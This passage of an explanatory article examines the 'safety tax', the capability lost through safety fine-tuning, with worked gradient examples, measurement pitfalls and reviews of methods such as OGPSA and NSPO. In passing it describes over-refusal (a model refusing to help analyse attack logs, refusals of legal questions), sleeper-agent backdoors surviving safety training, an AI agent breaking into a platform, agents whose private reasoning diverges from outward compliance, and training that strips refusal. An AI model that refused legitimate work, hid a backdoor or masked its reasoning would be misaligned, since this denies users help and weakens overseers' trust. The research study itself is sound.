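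The terms in brackets are interference. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, both terms are zero and the safety change doesn't affect the old computation. Otherwise, the size of the interference depends on how far the directions overlap. To refute the premise of shared machinery, researchers would need to find negligible overlap in real models. They could then confirm the finding by switching off whatever produces harmful answers and checking that useful answers stay the same. The overlap needn't be exactly zero, because a trained matrix usually responds at least slightly to every direction.

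The premise that no treatment can be selective is already doubtful in medicine. Some patients keep a graft without drugs, which shows that an immune system can lose one response and keep the rest. Developers also have an option that doctors lack, which is to mix ordinary useful examples into the safety data. The same training then reinforces wanted behaviour while it suppresses unwanted behaviour.

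*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt at selectivity, called OGPSA. The method computes gradients on a few small datasets that represent general abilities. It then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along those gradients and updates the weights with what remains. This makes the dot product in the earlier formula zero, so a small step should leave the chosen abilities almost unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover large steps or abilities the developer left out.

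Results with another method, PEARL, also count against the premise. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests PEARL on models deliberately trained to misbehave, some in response to a narrow trigger and some to a broad one. It measures separately whether the suppressed behaviour returns and whether the models can still do their tasks. With PEARL, models from two families rarely misbehaved and kept their accuracy. But a behaviour just trained into a model may be easier to remove without harming other abilities than one learned in pretraining. A stronger refutation would be a method that sharply lowers the harmful score on unfamiliar kinds of request, with no detectable loss on a broad set of abilities that its designers didn't choose.

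A developer can test whether harm rises with dose by training copies of one reference model on increasing amounts of safety data. If the copies all performed as well as the reference model, the premise would be false. It would also be false if a loss appeared at the smallest dose and never grew, which might happen if the model had only adopted an answer format that the scoring program couldn't read. The training method has to stay the same for every copy. Otherwise the comparison would be poor evidence about the effect of dose, like the one between tacrolimus and cyclosporine in the Symphony trial.

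The premise about attribution is where studying models has the biggest advantage over studying patients, because a developer can keep the reference model as an untreated copy. But a before-and-after comparison shows only that something about the extra training did harm, and training on any 1,000 narrow examples might do the same. To attribute the harm to the safety content, researchers need to train another copy for just as long on harmless examples of similar length and style. If that copy lost as much, the loss would be an effect of fine-tuning in general. The premise would also fail if the loss were too small for any affordable test to distinguish from chance, although a small loss could still exist.

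Comparing models from different developers provides much weaker evidence. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found essentially no correlation between their rates of violating safety rules and of refusing harmless instructions (ρ = −0.099). Within families of consistently safe models, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Models from different developers differ in so many ways that a trade-off within each family can disappear when researchers pool the families.

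### Two ways to match the parts

The analogy so far compares safety fine-tuning to the drug. One could just as naturally compare the model's safeguards to the immune system, since both have to recognise threats and stop them. Excessive caution then resembles autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue.

The two mappings differ on whether an ability is lost or withheld. An ability is lost if no ordinary prompt elicits it any longer, and withheld if the model still has it but refuses, hedges or answers in another form.

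| | Safety training as the drug | Safeguards as the immune system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers correspond to | organ rejection | infection |
| Expected harm | weaker abilities in general, including unrelated ones | refusal of harmless requests that look harmful |
| Affected abilities are | lost | withheld |
| Tests that would detect it | MATH500, GPQA | XSTest |
| Remedy | a lower dose or more selective training | better recognition of what is harmless |

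If a model solves fewer competition problems after safety fine-tuning but refuses no more harmless requests than before, the result fits the drug mapping. If it solves the same problems but refuses a harmless request, such as one to explain how to stop a program, the result fits the autoimmune mapping. Both harms could occur in the same model, so evidence for one mapping doesn't rule out the other.

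If safety training acts like an immunosuppressive drug, a developer should use less of it. But if the problem resembles an autoimmune disease, the developer may need more safety training, with examples that teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this second problem, in which strengthening a model's tendency to refuse toxic prompts may also make it refuse a disproportionate number of harmless prompts with similar wording.

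A recent case shows how this can hurt the people safeguards should protect. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company asked a commercial language model to help analyse logs of the attack. The model refused on safety grounds, according to *when guardrails go wrong*, and the company used an open model, GLM 5.2, instead. The refusal may have come from a separate filter rather than from fine-tuning, so the case doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused the harm.

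Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, found a similar problem in a toy experiment on handwritten digits. They gave an image classifier an "immune-like" defence that quarantined suspicious training data. The defence caught all the poisoned examples, but an overly aggressive setting reduced the classifier's performance.

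In the autoimmune mapping, anything that weakens the safeguards corresponds to an immunosuppressive drug. Reasoning training can undo earlier safety training, so it fits that description better than safety fine-tuning does. Calling the safeguards an immune system and safety training an immunosuppressant mixes the two mappings.

### Who has made the comparison

In July 2026 a writer on an AI forum argued that safety training makes a model more vulnerable, as immunosuppression does a patient. On this view, the training stops a model from expressing harmful patterns but leaves the internal representations behind them intact, so an attacker can still bring out the patterns. The writer's main evidence is Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The misbehaviour survived later safety training. The writer proposes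 instead to train models on accounts of dangerous reasoning that also show how to recognise and correct it, and compares this with how T cells mature in the thymus.

The thymus is an awkward example, because T cells with an unwanted response die there rather than being kept with a warning attached. The argument also depends on shared machinery, since suppressing harmful patterns would weaken a model's defences only if those patterns also helped it to recognise attacks. The author gives no measurement of that. Even if the claim is right, it concerns safety rather than usefulness, because a model could become easier to attack without scoring lower on any capability benchmark.

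The author calls the idea a hypothesis and suggests ways to disprove it. One prediction is that models trained in the proposed way should be harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). The author concedes that an argument from a single biological analogy is fragile, and that training a response can backfire, as in autoimmune disease or antibody-dependent enhancement, in which partial immunity makes a later infection worse.

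To strengthen the case, the author adds examples from outside biology, such as American forests where decades of suppressing small fires let fuel build up and made later fires worse. By Bartha's standard this adds little, because a model's weights don't change while it refuses requests, so there is no counterpart to the accumulating fuel.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes a broader comparison to iatrogenesis, or harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist, ran simulations in which groups of agents built on commercial models interacted under different rules. As the rules became more complex, the agents' private text diverged further from their outward compliance. Under the heaviest rules, the agents complied completely, but their private monologues were full of conflict about complying.

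Fukui is unusually explicit about the limits of the comparison, noting that the agents have no motives, no continuity over time and no bodies that suffer consequences. Fukui also names three results that would have counted against the comparison, including a finding that more complex rules made no difference to this split. But the most complex rules were a set of principles and a self-monitoring procedure that Fukui added to the agents' prompt. The experiment therefore varied instructions, not the amount of safety fine-tuning, and it had no reference model. Telling an agent to monitor itself may also produce conflicted monologues without any deeper disorder.

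Fukui points out that a treatment can suppress the reports that would reveal its side effects, which is a real problem for measurement. Tests that rely on what a model writes about itself could therefore miss damage. Scores on mathematics problems are less affected.

The related paper *Alignment Backfire* (2026) instead compares safety measures to helmet rules in youth ice hockey, which one study associated with more aggressive play. The harm in that case comes from players changing their behavior, so the example does not support the premise of shared machinery.

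Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, use the comparison more modestly. They compare immune systems, cybersecurity and AI alignment to find design principles, with methods for aligning and checking models in the role of the immune system. Reis and La Cava suggest that developers should turn down detectors that raise too many false alarms, just as the body removes overreactive T cells. They admit that the fields don't correspond perfectly and that any such analogy has "inherent limitations". This does little to weaken their proposals, because developers can test a design idea wherever it came from.

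Reis and La Cava also recommend that developers check a model with different methods from those they used to align it, since similar methods can miss the same fault. This advice also applies to measuring lost abilities. A developer who protects mathematics during safety fine-tuning and then tests only mathematics could find no loss, even if the model had lost knowledge of law or chemistry.

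## What counts as a safety tax

The safety tax is the fall in a model's general capability that safety fine-tuning causes. To measure it, a developer gives the same test to the reference model and the safety-tuned model and subtracts one score from the other:

T = S_ref − S_safe

Scores are usually percentages of correct answers, so T is in percentage points. A positive T means the safety-tuned model did worse, and a negative T means it did better, which can happen because training on safety data sometimes also helps with a useful task. A T of zero means the overall score did not change, although the model may have gained on some questions and lost on others.

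### Getting the subtraction right

The safety tax has to be measured against the model's score just before safety fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' results, the ordinary Qwen model averaged 40.76% across AIME24, GPQA and MATH500, the reasoning model built from it averaged 63.40%, and that reasoning model averaged 56.31% after training on SafeChain. The safety tax is therefore 7.09 points. Comparing the finished model with the ordinary Qwen model would hide this loss, because the earlier reasoning training raised the score enough to leave a net gain of 15.55 points.

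The test also has to stay the same, including the instructions, the limit on answer length and the marking. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on the same 30 AIME24 problems as the earlier study. It solved 8 (26.7%) before safety fine-tuning on DirectRefusal and 6 (20.0%) after, a tax of 6.7 percentage points. In the earlier study the model solved 12 (40.0%) before safety training, and using that score as the baseline would raise the tax to 20 points. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, list sensitivity to prompt wording among several reasons why a score means little without details of how researchers ran the test.

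Some definitions of the safety tax exclude gains in performance. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any negative tax as zero. Under this rule, a model that loses 3 points on one test and gains 3 on another has an average tax of 1.5 points instead of zero. Chance moves scores in both directions, so even harmless training looks slightly harmful on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That definition assumes a loss that experiments should test for.

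The subtraction is harder to interpret when developers mix useful examples into the safety data, because the safety-tuned model then gets practice that the reference model never had. A tax of zero could mean that the safety data did no harm, or that it did harm and the useful data made up for it. Sun and colleagues' training method compares each mixed update with an update on the reasoning data alone, which isolates the harm done by the safety data. A developer could do the same for a whole training run by training a second copy of the model on only the useful examples.

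### Where the term came from

"Alignment tax" is the older and wider term. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was explaining that someone might compromise on alignment because making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants could conflict with making it competent. Wang and colleagues trace the underlying trade-off further back, to image classifiers that became less accurate on ordinary images when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading ones.

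Researchers soon began measuring the tax in language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., Anthropic, 2021) studied it partly with models trained on code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022), which reported work on GPT-3, pointed out that a high tax would give developers a reason not to adopt a technique and to leave very capable systems unaligned.

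Their training had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks. To limit the damage, they mixed pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. Leaving out some details, the training program then maximised

(average reward for responses) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that γ controls how much the pretraining text counts, and that setting it to zero gives the ordinary method. A larger γ penalizes the model more for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that learning from human feedback was a low-tax technique. But *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* points out that mixing in pretraining text takes more computing power and adds a setting that developers have to tune. The mixing also only counteracts harmful updates and doesn't rule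 them out.

Most of that training was meant to make the model more helpful, so the performance the model lost was an alignment tax but only partly a safety tax. Huang and colleagues used "safety tax" more narrowly in 2025, to mean the reasoning accuracy a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes three taxes: worse performance, the effort and money that alignment takes, and the delay before release. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts developer time and extra computing. Capability tests don't measure effort, time, money or computing, and a method that needs more of these can harm performance less. On eight H200 processors, Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to train s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and about 15 to train it on SafeChain,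 whose examples contain much longer reasoning, but SafeChain reduced the model's accuracy far less.

Over-refusal is also measured separately, because it concerns different prompts. It counts toward the safety tax only when the model refuses questions on the capability test.

The reverse effect, in which reasoning training makes a model less safe, is easy to confuse with the safety tax because both link better reasoning with worse safety. But there the developer trains for capability and loses safety. Huang and colleagues compared three reasoning models built from the same Qwen model:

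| Reasoning model | Gain on GPQA (points) | Rise in harmful score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 18.2 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek32B | 15.2 | 34.0 |
| LIMO32B | 9.1 | 12.8 |

The models that gained more reasoning ability also became more harmful, but three models with a common ancestor are weak evidence for a general rule. Reasoning models aren't necessarily unsafe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The comparison ranks finished models, so we can't tell from it how reasoning training alone affected their safety.

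### Lost and withheld ability

A capability score counts the questions that the grader marks right. To earn a mark, a model has to finish an answer that the grader can read, and the answer has to be correct. So the score, as a fraction, is

S = r × a

where r is the share of questions with a complete, readable answer and a is the share of those answers that are correct.

Suppose a reference model gives a readable answer to every question and gets 75% right. After safety fine-tuning it scores 60%, a tax of 15 points. If it still gives a readable answer to every question, then its accuracy on those answers, a, has fallen from 0.75 to 0.60, and it may have lost some ability. If instead the share of questions with a readable answer, r, has fallen from 1 to 0.80 and a is still 0.75, the model is as accurate as before on the questions it answers, and it may be withholding answers to the rest.

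These two numbers are only preliminary evidence of which kind of failure has occurred, since the unanswered questions may not be typical. If a model stopped answering exactly the hard questions it could no longer solve, r would fall but a would stay high. To identify the failure, the developer has to examine the questions that earned no mark.

### Refusals and misread answers

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists ten requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused. One was "How can I legally evict a tenant?" The model apologised that it couldn't advise on how to evict a tenant illegally. That reply would get no marks on a law exam, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't know eviction law.

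To check whether a model can answer the questions it refused, a developer can ask them again in different words. On a multiple-choice test, the developer can also write the start of the reply, such as "The correct option is", and let the model continue. If the model now picks the right option much more often than chance, it was able to answer the questions it had refused. The reference model should get the same prompts, in case the changes make the questions easier for any model.

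Some replies are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish "f word", and it found one after more than 700 words of reasoning. After training on SafeChain, the model still answered, but with other vulgar words instead of the one it had found before. Huang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning may have got worse, but it may also have been avoiding the word, or the difference may have been chance. A developer could separate chance from a real change by putting the question to both models many times.

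In other cases the answer is right but the grader rejects it. A program that looks for "0.5" may reject "1/2", and one that looks for a letter may miss "the third option". Safety fine-tuning can cause this without affecting the model's mathematical ability, since it often teaches the model to format its responses differently. Checking for this takes little work because the developer already has the model's answers. A person or a second language model grades them again for content, and if the tax disappears, only the model's way of writing had changed. Xie and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, as their grader, which should reduce this problem.

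A low score can be enough to show that answers are missing. When Xie and colleagues trained a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, it scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Questions on that test have at most ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10%. Unless the model's readable answers were less accurate than random guesses, at least 57% of its replies contained no answer that the grader could read. We can't tell from the score whether the model refused, used the wrong format or ran out of space.

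### Answers that run out of space

A test usually limits how many tokens a model may write, and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. Reasoning models are especially prone to this. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. Before any safety fine-tuning, they tested the reasoning model s1.1-7B alongside an ordinary chat model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

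| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 23.7% | 39.9% |
| MATH500 | 19.2% | 81.4% |
| GSM8K | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.4% | 28.7% |

The reasoning model, s1.1-7B, was well ahead on three tests but scored exactly half as much on the fourth, MMLU-Pro. Taken at face value, the MMLU-Pro result suggests that it knew much less about subjects such as law and engineering. That is hard to reconcile with its 16-point lead on GPQA, which tests PhD-level science.

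A likelier explanation is that s1.1-7B often reached 5,000 tokens while it was still reasoning, whereas Qwen wrote a short explanation and chose an option. If Qwen finished every answer and s1.1-7B was equally accurate whenever it finished, then s1.1-7B finished half of its answers (28.7/57.4). On this reading, the test measured how often a model can name the right option within 5,000 tokens, which matters to anyone who pays by the token but is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

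This explanation is an inference, because Xie and colleagues' main text doesn't count unfinished answers. They do report that some of the models' attempts to rephrase safety examples didn't finish within 5,000 tokens. But the same limit applied to MATH500 and GPQA, where s1.1-7B did well, so it can explain the result only if the model wrote more on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because it had up to ten options to work through. A marking fault that affected only MMLU-Pro would produce the same pattern. The chat model's 19.2% on MATH500 also looks suspicious, because its 32-billion-weight relative scored 65.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The set-up may have missed correct answers from both s1.1-7B and the chat model.

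A developer could settle the matter by counting the answers that reached the limit, letting the model continue those up to about 20,000 tokens, and marking them again. If the score rose well above 28.7%, the model had the ability but had lacked the tokens to show it. If the model finished and was still wrong, it probably couldn't answer those questions. Leaving out the unfinished answers would inflate the score, because hard questions tend to take longer.

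The limit also affects the safety tax, since s1.1-7B was the reference model in these experiments. It scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, so the measured tax could never exceed 28.7 points, even if fine-tuning had destroyed everything the model knew. If safety fine-tuning made the model's reasoning shorter, more answers would fit within the limit, and the extra marks could hide a real loss, while longer reasoning could produce a measured tax when the model had lost no ability.

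### Skills that return after a little training

A model can also fail every question of a certain kind, in every wording the developer tries, and then recover after a small amount of training on something else. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. The second task was judging the tone of financial discussions, and the model scored 71.25% on it straight after training. That score fell to 0% after the fifth task, science questions, and returned to 62.41% after the sixth, arithmetic. Arithmetic problems can't have taught the model about finance, so it must have kept most of the ability throughout. The score of 0% is further evidence, because a model that picked labels at random would have got some right. Not every skill came back, though, as the science score fell from 59.34% to 24.50% after the arithmetic training and stayed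 near there.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, the researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on 100,000 of these biographies, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then taught it facts about 20,000 others. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

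They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so any correct answer had to come from knowledge the model already had. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training reached 96%. The model had permanently forgotten only about 4% of the facts, even though its score had fallen by roughly 90 points.

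This retraining test is the right check when a safety-tuned model no longer responds to rewording, clearer instructions or a longer limit. The developer briefly retrains the model on neutral examples that don't overlap with the test, and retrains the reference model the same way. If the gap between the two closes, the safety training had blocked the ability without erasing it. The check is less conclusive for skills than for facts. Practice on one algebra problem helps with another, so a model that had lost its algebra might relearn some of it during the retraining. The less retraining it takes to close the gap, the less likely it is that the model relearned the skill.

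Spurious forgetting doesn't fit neatly into either category. Users lose the ability because no ordinary request can bring it out. But the developer can restore it with a little retraining, much as some lymphomas shrink once doctors reduce the immunosuppressive drugs and the patient's T cells recover.

Zheng and colleagues also removed and then restored a safety-trained model's ability to refuse. Training on ten examples that cast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent" cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The result shows how easily training can switch refusal off and on, but it doesn't show whether useful skills survive safety fine-tuning in the same way.

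Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain why some forgetting is reversible. In their simplified model of memory, each fact links a key (the subject of a question) to an answer. Keys resemble one another, so each one has a shared part and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is common to all keys, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys share. Training on new facts changes the model's internal representation h of an old fact at a rate of about

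dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If all the new answers are of one kind, these gradients point the same way and δ̄ is large. Every old fact then shifts in the same direction, and the model starts giving the new kind of answer to the old questions. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so removing the shift makes most of them readable again. If the new answers are varied, the gradients largely cancel, and the old facts fade slowly, one by one. Nothing simple reverses that second kind of forgetting.

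A small language model trained on invented biographies behaved as this account predicts. When the new answers were all of one kind, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered while it was still training only on new facts, and later declined slowly. A developer who tested it during the collapse would have greatly overestimated the permanent loss.

Every response in DirectRefusal opens with the same short thought and then refuses, though the wording of the refusals can differ. If the same mechanism operates in safety fine-tuning, a large part of the tax from such data should be reversible. This remains a prediction because Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, not refusal training. A developer could test it by giving the safety-tuned model and the reference model the same few harmless examples and measuring how much of the gap closes.

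## Why training against one behaviour can damage others

If a model does worse at algebra after safety training, the training must have changed something that its algebra depends on, whether the model has lost the ability or just no longer uses it. The analogy's first two premises are that wanted and unwanted behaviour share machinery, and that safety fine-tuning cannot act on the unwanted behaviour alone. The main mechanism researchers propose is gradient interference, in which a training step that lowers the loss on safety data raises the loss on a useful task.

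### A safety step with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its capability loss measures how badly it does a useful task, and its safety loss measures how badly it fits the safety data. At the current weights, the gradient of the capability loss is (1, 0), so raising the first weight slightly raises the capability loss by the same amount, and a small change to the second has no effect on it. The gradient of the safety loss is (−3, 4), so slightly raising the first weight or lowering the second reduces the safety loss.

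With a learning rate of 0.1, the training program takes the step

−0.1 × (−3, 4) = (0.3, −0.4)

For a small step, each loss changes by the inner product of the step and that loss's gradient:

Capability loss: (1, 0) · (0.3, −0.4) = 0.3

Safety loss: (−3, 4) · (0.3, −0.4) = −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5

Training on the safety data pushes the first weight up, which increases the capability loss. To avoid this, the program can remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient. That turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4), and the step becomes (0, −0.4). The capability loss then does not change, and the safety loss still falls by 1.6.

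Protecting the useful task reduced the step's safety progress by 36% (0.9 of 2.5), which the developer can make up by training for about 1.56 times as many steps. So conflicting gradients force a choice between safety and capability only if removing the overlap leaves nothing, as it would if the safety gradient were (−3, 0). If the safety gradient were (3, 4), the plain step would lower the capability loss by 0.3, and removing the overlap would eliminate that improvement.

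This holds only for small steps, because gradients change as the weights move. Suppose the capability loss also contains a curved term, half the square of the second weight, and that both weights start at zero. The gradient there is still (1, 0), so the protected step looks harmless, but it raises the capability loss by 0.08 and changes the capability gradient to (1, −0.4). If the program kept protecting the old direction for ten such steps, the second weight would reach −4 and the capability loss would rise by 8. To prevent this, the program has to recalculate the capability gradient as it goes.

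### A theory of the trade-off

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) sets out a similar theory about representations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. These numbers change with each input, unlike the model's weights.

In this theory, safety is a direction v* in the space of possible representations. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest. Together the capability directions span a subspace C, and the tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto it:

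τ = ‖P_C v*‖²

Since v* has length 1, τ runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Suppose the vectors in the example are directions in representation space instead of weight space. Dividing (−3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (−0.6, 0.8). The part along (1, 0) is −0.6, so τ is (−0.6)² = 0.36, the same as the share of safety progress lost with the protected step.

Young then derives a trade-off curve. It gives the largest safety gain ΔS available for each change in capability ΔC, if the representation can shift by a distance of at most B:

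ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Here α is the angle between the direction that improves safety and the direction that improves capability. In the example, cos α is −0.6 and sin α is 0.8. The plain step had a length of 0.5, so B is 0.5. After conversion back to units of safety loss, the curve passes through these points:

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.50 |
| −0.2 | 2.43 |
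| −0.1 | 2.26 |
| 0 | 2.00 |
| +0.1 | 1.66 |

A developer could get four-fifths of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability. The protected step achieved only 1.6 because removing the overlap also shortened the step from 0.5 to 0.4. A developer loses as much capability gaining the last 0.07 of safety as going from 2.00 to 2.26, so the trade-off is worst near the maximum.

Averaging a safety-tuned model's weights with those of the reference model is a common way to reduce the tax, but the same curve shows that it gains less safety than is possible for the same capability loss. In this theory, a halfway average keeps half of each effect, here a capability loss of 0.15 and a safety gain of 1.25. On the curve, that loss comes with a gain of 2.36.

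The tax rate predicts harm poorly on its own because squaring removes the sign, so a developer also needs to know the angle. τ is 1 both when the safety and capability directions are identical and when they are opposite, but complete conflict occurs only when they are opposite. If they were identical, the formula for the curve would reduce to ΔS = ΔC, and safety and capability would rise together. Young, however, describes the identical case as one in which any safety gain requires a capability loss.

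Young also splits the tax rate into a part that would shrink as models grow and a part that wouldn't. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. With m′ unrelated capabilities and d dimensions, this accidental overlap adds about m′/d to the tax rate, or 0.01 for 40 capabilities in 4,000 dimensions. The rest comes from real connections between tasks. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require understanding what the reader believes, and a bigger model would still need that skill for both. Young predicts that as models grow, the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off above zero.

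The theory depends on several assumptions:

- The model encodes safety and each capability as straight directions, and safety needs only one direction or a few.
- Training shifts representations only slightly. A large shift could turn the directions themselves.
- A shift of a given length uses up the same amount of the budget B in every direction. Young gives a version without this assumption, in which the angles change.
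- One average shift can stand for the shifts on all inputs. That suits benchmark averages but not attacks that look for the worst input.
- Accidental overlaps behave as they would if features pointed in random directions. Only the prediction about model size needs this.

The theory also doesn't fully match training, which changes weights. The same weight change shifts the representation differently for each input, so two gradients could conflict in the weights even if the average representations of safety and capability hardly overlapped.

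Young reports no experiments but suggests a practical one. A developer would measure the angles before any safety fine-tuning, use them to rank abilities by how much each is expected to decline, then train the model and check the ranking. If the ranking was wrong, the theory would be wrong about real models, even though the algebra is right.

### Removing the overlap from real gradients

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests OGPSA, a method that makes the same correction as the two-weight example, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The safety data was 10,000 examples from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Two capability gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, defined what to protect, and a couple of hundred examples were enough to compute each. The paper compares OGPSA with three other remedies: averaging the trained weights with the original ones, LoRA (which trains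 a small set of additional weights), and mixing 10,000 general examples into the training.

The results below are for Llama after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. MMLU tests general knowledge, and AdvGLUE tests performance on language tasks with deliberately misleading wording. Higher is better in every column.

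| Version of Llama | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 46.3 |
| Plain safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 34.5 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 43.7 |
| With LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 26.3 |
| With general data | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 44.7 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 43.7 |

Plain safety training lowered the model's IFEval score by 24 points but its MMLU score by only 2. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at doing exactly what a prompt asks, which could reflect a new way of answering rather than a lost ability. OGPSA recovered 14 of the 24 points and lost about 5 points on StrongReject. Averaging recovered more of IFEval but lost 17 points on StrongReject. Lighter plain training might also have produced scores between those of the reference model and the fully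 trained one, so OGPSA's advantage is that it kept StrongReject above 94 while recovering capability.

On Qwen, the IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with plain training but only to 64.0 with OGPSA, and the StrongReject score did not get worse. MMLU fell more with OGPSA than with plain training, from 73.5 for the reference model to 70.6 and 72.1 respectively, possibly because general knowledge wasn't one of the two protected directions.

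LoRA did worst on every capability test in the table, although it trains far fewer parameters. Young estimates that if capabilities point in all directions equally, a low-rank change like this should disturb each one by only about 0.2%. The Llama result suggests that they don't, or that the training settings were unusually harsh. LoRA also cut Llama's score on GPQA to 10.3%, far below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. The reference model scored only 22.9% on GPQA, so the test can't measure a loss of scientific ability here.

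*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* summarises each method by its average relative gain over the reference model on ten tests. For the Llama versions above, this was 19.7% with plain training and 33.0% with OGPSA. The average is misleading because one of the tests is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which the reference model scored only 1.9%. Plain training lowered that score to 0.28% and OGPSA raised it to 3.28%, so a difference of three points in score became a difference of 158 percentage points in relative gain. Without SimpleQA, plain training has the higher average gain, at 31.4% compared with 28.6% for OGPSA. The paper itself advises readers to look at the individual tests as well as the average.

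### Is interference really the cause?

OGPSA might work for a reason unrelated to overlap, perhaps by slowing the training. Its ablations (reruns with one part of the method changed) are more informative about this than its overall scores. On Qwen with preference training alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without protection. The score was 1.94% when the method protected only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17% when it protected only the truthfulness gradient. The benefit therefore depended on which gradient the method protected, which a general slowing of training wouldn't explain.

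Another ablation tests whether a capability gradient goes out of date, as it did in the curved two-weight example. When the gradient was computed only once, at the start, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than with no protection. Refreshing it every ten steps gave 2.91%, every five steps 3.35% and every two steps 3.49%. These differences are small, and the model nearly always fails this test, but the score rises with more frequent refreshing, as the theory predicts.

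In a space with about 7 billion dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any two others, so removing two directions from a random gradient would change almost nothing. If removing two capability gradients from the safety gradient visibly changes the trained model, the safety gradient must overlap with them far more than it would by chance. That is some evidence that safety and capabilities share mechanisms in the weights, although run-to-run variation could account for some of the smaller differences.

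Some results don't fit the first-order theory. Removing part of the safety gradient should slow progress on safety, yet on Qwen with preference training it raised StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6. It also lifted Llama's SimpleQA score above the reference model's, which is hard to explain if the method only preserves capability. The theory describes losses on the training and reference data, and benchmark scores may not track those losses. The paper lists other possible causes of the tax, including data choice, poorly calibrated refusals and optimiser settings. Safety data written in an unfamiliar style could also do harm.

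### Changing only what ordinary tasks don't use

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter form of protection, called NSPO. For example, one part of a layer might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₂ is zero whenever the model does ordinary tasks, training can change w₂ by any amount without affecting those tasks. NSPO looks for unused directions, like that of x₂, and confines safety training to them.

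To find them, the researchers gave the original model 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs that reached each layer. If K is the matrix of those inputs and W the layer's weights, NSPO allows only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output on the recorded inputs then stays the same:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

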